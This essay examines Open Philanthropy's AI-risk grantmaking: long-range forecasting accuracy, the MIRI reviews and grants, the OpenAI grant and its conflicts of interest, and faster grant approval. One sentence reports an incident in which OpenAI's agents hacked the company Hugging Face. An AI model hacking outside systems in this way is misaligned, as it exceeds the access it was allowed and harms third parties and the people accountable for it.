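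Hoffman agrees with Karnofsky that improving the far future is much more important than any short-run gain, and he shares Open Philanthropy's assessment of the relevant risks from AI. But he objects to the way effective altruists ask for trust. He wants each organisation to do one narrow job and seek support for that job alone. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 6*, he suggests that GiveWell concentrate on finding charities with good evidence and stop advising Good Ventures on how much to give, which he sees as a conflict of interest.

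He also wanted someone from outside Open Philanthropy, and ideally from outside effective altruism, to run at least one of the EA Funds. His suggestions included the economist Chris Blattman, who had run a randomised trial in response to an argument about whether sweatshops help the poor. An outside manager, a paid reviewer or a public count of hits would each give someone who didn't share the funder's assumptions a chance to find its mistakes, while still leaving the funder free to make speculative grants.

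## Whether a probability based on argument and trusted advisers can carry a decision

A paid reviewer could have told Open Philanthropy whether it was reasoning carefully about AI, but even careful people may be unable to put useful probabilities on events decades away. A funder who chooses by expected value depends on those probabilities. Karnofsky thought months of discussion with well-informed advisers could produce a probability worth acting on, while his critics doubt that such a probability means much.

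If Karnofsky is right, forecasts based on argument and trusted advisers should be calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. They should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. If the critics are right, the stated probabilities should have little to do with what happens.

It takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate, because a handful of events can easily all fail to happen whether each had a 10% chance or a 1% chance. A funder of long shots has to make many grants for the same reason.

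### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose three people forecast whether ten grants will succeed, and five of the grants do:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for every grant | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five grants, of which four succeed, and 20% for the other five, of which one succeeds | 0.16 |
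| Clara | 100% for Ben's first five grants and 0% for the others | 0.20 |

Eight of Ben's forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10, or 0.16. Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help a funder choose between the grants. Forecasters call this ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones "resolution". Clara sorts the grants exactly as Ben does but scores worse because she is overconfident.

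The Brier score is less useful for forecasts of unlikely events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 10%, her score will on average be only (0.10 − 0.01)², or 0.0081, worse than if she had said 1%. But a funder who relied on her forecast would overestimate the expected value of a grant tenfold.

### Forecasts about grants

In Prieto's 2022 review, Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217 on their own grant forecasts, a little better than Ann. They were mostly well calibrated, even at the low end. Events they gave a 10% chance or less, 6% on average, happened 12% of the time, so staff were not exaggerating small chances.

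The staff forecasts were weak on resolution, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto relayed a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by learning the limits of their knowledge, but improving resolution requires researching each question. Staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. Karnofsky and his advisers spent far longer on theirs, so the staff's Brier score of 0.217 is weak evidence of how well Karnofsky and his advisers did.

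The scored forecasts may also be unrepresentative. Of the 1,345 that were ready to be scored, staff had marked only 743 as true or false, often because they waited to score the rest until a grant came up for renewal. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, but staff chose what to forecast and may have avoided distant events that looked unpredictable.

Prieto's review appears to be the only such check the organisation has published. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still forecast grant outcomes. On 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which had paid for research and tournaments outside the organisation, though other funds continue to make some forecasting grants.

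GiveWell had not reviewed its forecasts as a group until recently either. It made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, and 198 of them had results when it checked. It judged its score reasonable but thought the exercise needed a lot of work to become really useful.

Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, the outcomes of 69 of the 111 questions were known (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The forecasts covered periods of six months to more than six years. None of these exercises tests a forecast with a 20-year window.

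### Forecasts of ten years or more

A new experiment on long-range forecasting takes at least a decade, so Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, looked for old forecasts to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that he had learned very little from them. Many were too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be.

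Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so it was hard to judge whether being right half the time was a good result, as it would be for someone who claimed to be 50% sure, or a bad one, as it would be for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. Few studies allowed a comparison with a simple rule. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent studies had never checked how the forecasts turned out. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, which ran into some of the same problems.

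The best evidence he could point to came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting since the 1980s. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people for probability forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), with some funding from Open Philanthropy.

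Specialists did better than everyone else on one set of questions, about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. Over 10 and 25 years, they easily beat both a rule that predicted no change and a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Expertise did not help on the other set, about which countries' borders would change, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

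This is evidence against the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but it is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues say. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round very small chances down to zero, and zeros made up 65% of all answers. The study therefore can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

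Tetlock's team also chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists in 1988 could look at which governments had weapons programmes. In 2016 AI researchers could see recent progress in their field, but they had no earlier case of transformative AI to learn from.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky tried a simpler test. He asked a research group, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for their stories, so picking them did not mean picking people who had turned out to be right. In eight weeks Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and pulled out every prediction it could find. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), reported the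 results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous and near misses | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov foresaw that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Among the predictions that Arb's scorers considered difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

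Karnofsky thought these records were good enough for his purposes. The writers had put very little effort into their predictions, while forecasters of transformative AI had surveyed researchers, examined counterarguments and trained themselves to use probabilities. He argued that if casual guesses are right this often, people should take the more careful ones seriously.

Dan Luu, a programmer who had scored a different group of futurists, thought Karnofsky was too generous. Luu objected that near misses should count as misses, which is why the last column of the table is lower. He also found that Arb had marked as right some statements that predicted nothing, including a string of questions about whether computers would make sport too predictable to enjoy.

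Karnofsky and Luu also disagreed about the record of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky called the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu pointed out that the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, which made the overall tally meaningless, and that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating close to "true".

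*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on a rationalist forum, accepted most of this criticism of the method. It then recounted the true predictions without the volunteers who had skipped a lot of questions, and got 3, 6 or 14 depending on whether it used the mean, median or most common rating. It also argued that Luu's standard was too strict, because predicting an event a year too early is a very different kind of error from predicting one that never comes close to happening.

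The exercise doesn't test calibration, whoever is right about the scoring, because the three writers seldom gave probabilities and Karnofsky did not ask Arb to work out how confident they had been. A funder who knows that Asimov was right about half the time still doesn't know whether events that forecasters give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

Luu's own results give Karnofsky some indirect support, because they favour asking AI researchers about AI. The futurists Luu could score were right no more than 10% of the time, and they tended to have only a superficial knowledge of their subjects. The people he found more accurate, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, had deep technical knowledge of what they were predicting. However, Luu admitted that he had picked these people from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

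### What experts and good forecasters expected of AI

A more recent tournament compared specialists with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. In 2022, 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reported the participants' results.

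Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. An AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had considered 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3% likely.

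On clean energy, specialists were further from the truth than superforecasters. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and specialists did so by more.

This fits Karnofsky's worry in 2016 that AI researchers might be too enthusiastic about their field. Experts in AI and in clean energy both expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the clean energy experts less accurate. A funder who takes advice from people inside a field can't tell beforehand whether their optimism will make them more or less accurate.

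Overall, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and members of both groups typically did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Karnofsky also combined people's views, but he had only six people, and they had worked on the question together, so their errors were less likely to cancel out.

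### The 2016 forecast ten years on

Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by May 2036. He avoided some of the faults Muehlhauser found in old forecasts by stating a probability, a date and a fairly detailed definition. But "at least 10%" covers everything from 10% to 100%. He can defend the forecast whether or not transformative AI arrives by then, because it allows a 90% chance that it won't and doesn't rule out a much higher chance that it will.

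As of December 2026, transformative AI has not arrived, at least by Karnofsky's test that AI could do most of 2016's full-time jobs unaided and at a similar cost. But AI has advanced a long way. In 2016, his examples of progress were programs that recognised images, transcribed speech and played Go. In 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament had thought unlikely so soon.

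The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The specialists' 2022 odds were close to Karnofsky's, though for a stricter test and an earlier date.

Everyday work has changed less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That is about four times the 2025 level, but still far from AI doing most of the work unaided.

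Karnofsky's 10% estimate now looks cautious. If the chance had been the same every year and nobody had learned anything since 2016, the estimate for the rest of the period would be about 5%. Few people who have followed the field would put the chance that low today.

Karnofsky deserves some credit for his forecast. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who said 10% will have given it ten times the probability of someone who said 1%. A forecast of exactly 10% would then have a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But it could still have been more useful than the alternatives, even though it was too low.

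Whether Karnofsky's method works is harder to judge from this result. Someone who gave every dramatic technology a 10% chance, without asking any advisers, would have made the same forecast about AI and would deserve the same credit. To distinguish careful investigation from that habit, we would need many forecasts made with his method, including forecasts about technologies that did not advance. His post contains only two others, about lab-grown meat and a cancer drug. People also have more reason to look up a 2016 forecast about AI because AI did advance.

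Dario Amodei, one of the three advisers Karnofsky relied on most, went on to co-found Anthropic, which builds advanced AI. When a forecaster helps bring about what he predicted, the outcome is weaker evidence of his foresight.

Karnofsky had also predicted that a more thorough investigation would still put the chance at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy later did a much larger one, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when that much would become affordable. In Karnofsky's summary, her model gave a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

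Luu criticised the model because its long-run probability ran from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and because its author was not an expert in computer hardware. He thought a plain guess would at least have made the uncertainty clear. A commenter on the forum reply, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, answered that the range covered enormous differences in the cost of computing, and that these differences mattered much less for the next 10 or 20 years. The findings of the larger investigation matched Karnofsky's prediction, but they are a weak check on it because his own organisation did the work.

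The evidence suggests that informed people can often tell more likely events from less likely ones, even many years ahead, but nobody has yet demonstrated that they can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance of something that has never happened. Karnofsky needed that ability if work on AI risk was worth funding at 10% but not at 1%. He did not need it if the work was worth funding even at 1%.

### The size of the danger

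Powerful AI could arrive soon and turn out to be safe. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and grants that reduce the danger by one part in a thousand. If its arrival now looks 80% likely, the chance that the grants prevent a catastrophe rises from one in 200,000 to one in 25,000. But if the chance that it then causes a catastrophe is really 0.5%, the chance that the grants prevent one falls to one in 250,000, which is lower than the estimate before AI made this progress.

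In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that the overall chance of a catastrophic accident was not high, and the rapid progress in AI since then doesn't test that guess. Results in mathematics show how capable AI has become, but not whether people can make a much more capable system pursue the goals they intend. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, because his guess was about transformative AI, which doesn't exist yet.

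A funder therefore still has to rely on judgement about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about the timing and the danger separately. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) it asked when AI would match people in all areas, and in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The second survey also covered smaller harms, such as financial losses from cybercrime. Forecasts of these smaller harms can be checked without waiting for a catastrophe, but someone who is right about cybercrime may still be wrong about the larger danger.

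The 2022 tournament gives little support for settling disagreements about the danger by trusting whoever has the best record. Participants' accuracy on the questions answered so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the best forecasters did not lean towards either side. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years see the long-term risks differently.

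## Whether trust and disclosure can replace outside evidence: the MIRI and OpenAI grants

Funders can't yet use forecasting records to decide whom to believe about the danger from AI, so Open Philanthropy relied on people it had come to trust. Karnofsky saw this as an advantage. At a New York event in May 2017, he said that donors with billions to give could build their own relationships of trust (transcript in Open Philanthropy, 2017).

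But trusted people may share a funder's mistakes or stand to gain from its decisions. Karnofsky's 2016 safeguards against both problems were disclosure, a search for counterarguments and advice from colleagues without personal ties. Open Philanthropy explained its first grants to MIRI and OpenAI at length, so readers can see how far it followed these safeguards.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research

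MIRI turned to technical research in 2013, after years of mainly publicising the dangers of AI. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, studied the mathematics of how a reliable reasoning machine should work. One problem was logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a computer might need to bet on the trillionth digit of pi before it had time to calculate it. Another problem was how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

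Few people had the background to judge this work, and it often didn't fit any academic subfield. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student to review four of them. Two of four technical advisers also reviewed each of these results. The advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the friends who had helped Karnofsky with his forecast, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Daniel Dewey, by then the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research would make advanced AI safer. MIRI wanted to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

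Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, and staff asked for work by its newer researchers partly so that he wouldn't review his own. Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI. In his plans for AI, which GiveWell published in May 2016, Karnofsky mentioned this as an example of how well connected Open Philanthropy was.

Despite these connections, reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper he or she had read. The advisers' comments suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. There was also a strong consensus that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That possibility was Karnofsky's main reason for giving AI such a high priority.

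MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed in the time they had, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work. But a funder would then have had no practical way to find out if the research was bad, and in 2012 Karnofsky had complained that MIRI avoided tests it might fail.

Open Philanthropy published anonymous versions of the outside reviews of the three finished papers, along with the reviews by the three advisers who agreed to publication. The advisers' list of open problems remained private, so readers could check Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI more easily than its reasons for working on AI.

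### Why MIRI received $500,000 anyway

Staff had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. They decided against it because of the reviews, but thought they could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2016) said it was the largest grant it had ever received.

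Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money at all partly because the reviewers might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Staff also wanted more people and a wider range of ideas in a very small field, and they hoped MIRI's new research on machine learning would be better.

Other reasons had little to do with future research. MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Staff also felt they owed MIRI something for the time its senior people had spent on the review.

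The reviews therefore changed the size of the grant but probably not whether MIRI would get one. A funder can reasonably reward good past work, since this encourages others to start early on neglected problems. Counting uncertainty about the research in its favour is harder to defend, because the same argument could justify funding any project that experts find difficult to assess.

Open Philanthropy's staff took counterarguments seriously. They wrote that they remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core work despite "a great deal of effort" to understand the case for it. They also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or afraid to work on it. MIRI's staff read this criticism before Open Philanthropy published it.

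Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To keep its funding at that point, MIRI would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case for its existing research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### Larger grants with shorter explanations

MIRI's funding grew much faster than the published evidence for its research:

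| Grant | Amount | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Mostly unfavourable reviews, outweighed by MIRI's other benefits |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very favourable review of a single result |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, including a later addition | The average of a committee's votes |
| April 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The average of a committee's votes |

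The 2017 review covered "logical induction", the result that outside reviewers had not seen a year earlier. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally considered outstanding in the field. On balance, its technical advisers' opinions still left staff sceptical of MIRI's research, but staff now found it much more plausible that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made other AI grants by then, so they worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of its approach.

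Listening to one enthusiast fits Karnofsky's view that broad agreement rarely produces hits. But the more people a funder asks, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast by chance. If each of thirteen people (the eight outsiders, the four advisers and the new reviewer) had a 5% chance of loving a worthless piece of research, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them would love it.

Staff acknowledged the less favourable opinions, then raised MIRI's funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Readers can't tell how much weight the new review deserved, because they don't know who wrote it or how many other people staff had asked.

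A committee of staff and trusted outside advisers set the size of the next two grants. Each member voted on how to divide a budget among several groups, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. If one of five members votes to give a group $10 million and the others vote to give nothing, the group gets $2 million, whereas it would get nothing under majority rule. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that averaging was meant to give weight to individual judgement.

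The committee's reasons for supporting MIRI are harder to find. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and it used the same sentence about the 2020 grant. After that grant, MIRI (2020) expected to receive $4.38 million a year through Open Philanthropy, which was about 60% of its predicted budget and almost three times the annual amount that staff had rejected in 2016. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, contributed $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

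Open Philanthropy created the committee partly because it felt it wasn't giving its largest effective altruist grantees the "accountability, oversight and vetting" it would have liked. It also warned that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. Without that warning, many small donors might have taken a multimillion-dollar grant as a sign that somebody had checked thoroughly. But Open Philanthropy described the committee as "a small set of close-in people", so it brought in more opinions, but not much more independent ones. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022.

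### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. This was sixty times MIRI's first grant. Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week, and share responsibility with another director for overseeing safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this partnership instead. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money.

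Staff thought very few organisations in industry were trying to build transformative AI and had the talent to advance the field, and that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, they thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Staff found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so they preferred a close relationship with OpenAI to a bet on any one line of research. They also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who worked on it.

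They were right about OpenAI's importance. OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, are still among the leading AI developers almost ten years later.

Open Philanthropy said it based its view of OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' opinions, but two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI's prospects therefore also had strong reasons to favour it.

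Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this in two sentences at the end of its explanation, which was more useful to critics than a vague statement about possible conflicts would have been. But Karnofsky's 2016 safeguard was designed for a staff member who tells a decision-maker about a friendship so that the decision-maker can allow for it. Here, Karnofsky ran the organisation and would also take the board seat. Tuna and Moskovitz could have allowed for his ties, but they depended on his judgement about AI.

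Disclosing personal ties shows readers that a recommendation is weak evidence, but it doesn't give them better evidence. Suppose you start out 50% confident that a grant is good. If independent advisers would recommend 80% of good grants and 20% of bad ones, their recommendation should raise your confidence to 80%. If advisers with personal ties would recommend 95% of good grants and 70% of bad ones, their recommendation should raise it only to 58%, and you would still need an opinion from someone without those ties.

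Staff talked to safety groups and other AI laboratories before making the OpenAI grant, but Open Philanthropy did not name them or report what they thought. Unlike its explanation of the MIRI grant, its explanation of the OpenAI grant has no section on risks and reservations, and never discusses whether money for a leading laboratory might speed up a dangerous technology. Staff may have considered this privately. They wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate their full thinking about the size of the grant.

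In August of the same year, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported a grant of $2.5 million and noted that Nick Beckstead, who had investigated it for Open Philanthropy, was also one of the centre's trustees. As with the OpenAI grant, readers learned about the conflict, but the person who had it still investigated the grant.

Effective altruists disagreed about the OpenAI grant. Some didn't trust Karnofsky's judgement about AI enough to want him on the board. Others were glad that he had asked for a say in how OpenAI was run instead of just giving it money. Hoffman published his essay, in which he complained about borrowed reputation, within weeks.

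### Whether the grant reduced the danger

By January 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and many people blamed the company for starting an AI race. When Dwarkesh Patel raised the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky defended it. He agreed that faster progress was bad because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents, and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable". He also pointed out that the grant was largely meant to secure a part in OpenAI's early decisions, so someone could think OpenAI had done harm and still think the grant had done good.

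Moskovitz argued in an online discussion that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised more and created its for-profit company before 2019. He therefore hoped the grant had slowed AI progress slightly, and was sceptical that the grant had sped it up.

One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, with each draw costing $1 million and having a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded 100 draws, another $30 million would have raised its chance of a breakthrough from 63% to 73%. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. If OpenAI could have spent all of that, a breakthrough would have been almost certain without the extra $30 million. The effect of the money therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could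 have replaced it, and Moskovitz's account suggests that replacing it would not have been hard.

The grant may have had a larger effect by encouraging effective altruists to work at OpenAI. One defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he thought most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. He still considered the grant good because he thought the influence it gave Open Philanthropy outweighed any speedup it caused.

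There is little public evidence of that influence. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that he wasn't sure what could legally be made public, and that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask each year whether the partnership was making a concrete difference, but outsiders can't check the answer if the board's discussions are confidential.

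Some supporters pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to alignment over the next four years. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, so it is hard to credit him with the promise. A critic noted that computing power for training AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of its supply in 2027.

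In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four was Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. This shows that seats on the board gave people concerned about safety much less control than the formal rules suggested. Karnofsky may still have achieved something between 2017 and 2021, when OpenAI was smaller and its leaders may have been easier to persuade.

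The money probably made little difference either way, so the grant's value depended mainly on what Karnofsky did on the board, which outsiders can't see. A published study would not have helped much in 2017, since nobody could run a trial on joining OpenAI's board. But Open Philanthropy could have asked someone without ties to OpenAI to write the case against the grant, and published it.

### Where the advisers went

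Amodei, his sister and Olah left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. So two of the three advisers behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast co-founded a company that competes to build the technology they had warned about. Steinhardt became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Christiano started a nonprofit research group. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic. Moskovitz was one of its original investors, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted in the wiki entry *Dustin Moskowitz*.

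None of this shows that the advisers were self-interested in 2016, when Anthropic did not exist. People who sincerely expected powerful AI soon, and thought it dangerous, might well have decided to try to build it safely themselves. The advisers' careers may even be evidence that they believed what they told Karnofsky.

But a disclosure from 2017 can't cover interests that people acquired later, and these now matter to other grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory whose chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. There is no sign that the funder's ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, affected the investigation or the grant, but an outsider weighing Redwood's criticism of an AI company would want to know if its funder had ties to a rival.

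### Approval in twelve days

Coefficient Giving now makes decisions much faster. In September 2026, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff had also shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. For example, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

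Programme officers could already get some grants approved in 24 hours, and Karnofsky was also proud of some quick grants in science. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he mentioned gene drives against malaria and an experimental treatment for sepsis, where "everyone knows this is good, but we're the fastest". Such grants are the easiest to make quickly because there is little to argue about, whereas people disagree much more about which AI research will help.

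Coefficient Giving argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need time to hire and plan. It also expects other donors to bring a lot of new money into the field, and wants groups to be ready to use it well. It has too few staff for the work available, so spending longer on one proposal leaves them less time for others.

Whether to investigate before approving grants depends on how much time is left and how many bad grants the investigation would catch. Suppose transformative AI is three years away, and a funder can approve ten projects immediately or investigate them for three months first. If one of the ten is worthless, approving them all now produces 9 × 36 = 324 months of useful work. If the investigation catches the worthless project and the funder replaces it with a good one, waiting produces 10 × 33 = 330 months, which is almost the same. If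 only one project in twenty is worthless, approving immediately is better, with an average of 342 months. If transformative AI is ten years away and one project in ten is worthless, waiting is clearly better, at 1,170 months against 1,080.

This comparison leaves out the staff time saved by faster approval, which is a reason to favour speed. It also assumes that a bad project does no harm. The most serious objection to the OpenAI grant was that it might have made the danger from AI worse, and a funder should be willing to wait longer to avoid a grant that might do harm than to avoid one that achieves nothing.

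The MIRI review gives some support to people who want to make grants faster, because a long investigation is of little use if the funder will make the grant whatever it finds. After twelve reviews and about 100 hours of Dewey's time, Open Philanthropy was unsure about the research, but it went on to fund MIRI generously.

The problem with the OpenAI grant was that its supporters and reviewers were too closely connected, not that it was rushed. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose two people would each spot half of all bad grants. If they judge independently, a quarter of bad grants will get past both. If the second person always agrees with the first because they share the same friends and assumptions, half will. Coefficient Giving says its new approval structure leaves more decisions to people close to the grantmakers with the most context. These people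 are likely to know the subject well, but they are also more likely to share the investigator's blind spots. The announcement does not mention any new outside check to balance this.

Tsimerman's Fields Medal is good evidence of his mathematical ability, and anyone can verify it. It is much weaker evidence that he can run an institute or that top mathematicians will make AI safer. The $10 million is only an initial grant, so Coefficient Giving can ask outsiders about both questions before it gives more. With MIRI, Open Philanthropy held its most thorough public review before the smallest grant and published less of its reasoning as the amounts grew.

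## Whether the AI grants have produced large successes

Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, so people can now judge them by their results, regardless of how it chose them. A few of the grants should have done an enormous amount of good, or be well on the way to it, if Karnofsky was right about hits. If his critics were right, the money should have paid for many salaries and papers without making anyone much safer.

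### What a run of failures would show

One failed grant is almost no evidence against a funder that expects most of its grants to fail, but twenty failures in a row are harder to dismiss. Suppose a funder makes 20 independent grants and thinks each has a 10% chance of success, while a critic thinks the chance is only 1%:

| Successes among 20 grants | Probability if the funder is right | Probability if the critic is right |
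|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 82% |
| Exactly one | 27% | 17% |
| Two or more | 61% | 2% |

If all 20 grants fail, that result is nearly 7 times as likely if the critic is right as if the funder is. Someone who was 90% sure that the funder was right should drop to 57%. A single success is weak evidence for the funder, because it would happen about a sixth of the time even if the critic were right. Two or more would be very hard for the critic to explain.

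AI grants are harder to test this way, partly because their outcomes are not independent. Most of them can succeed only if advanced AI is dangerous and research done beforehand can make it safer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both are true. If they are, each grant has a 20% chance of success, and if they aren't, none can succeed. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that all 20 fail rises from 12% to about 51%. If the critic's 1% depends on the same assumptions, all 20 will fail about 83% of the time. Twenty failures would then favour the critic's estimate by only about 1.6 to 1.

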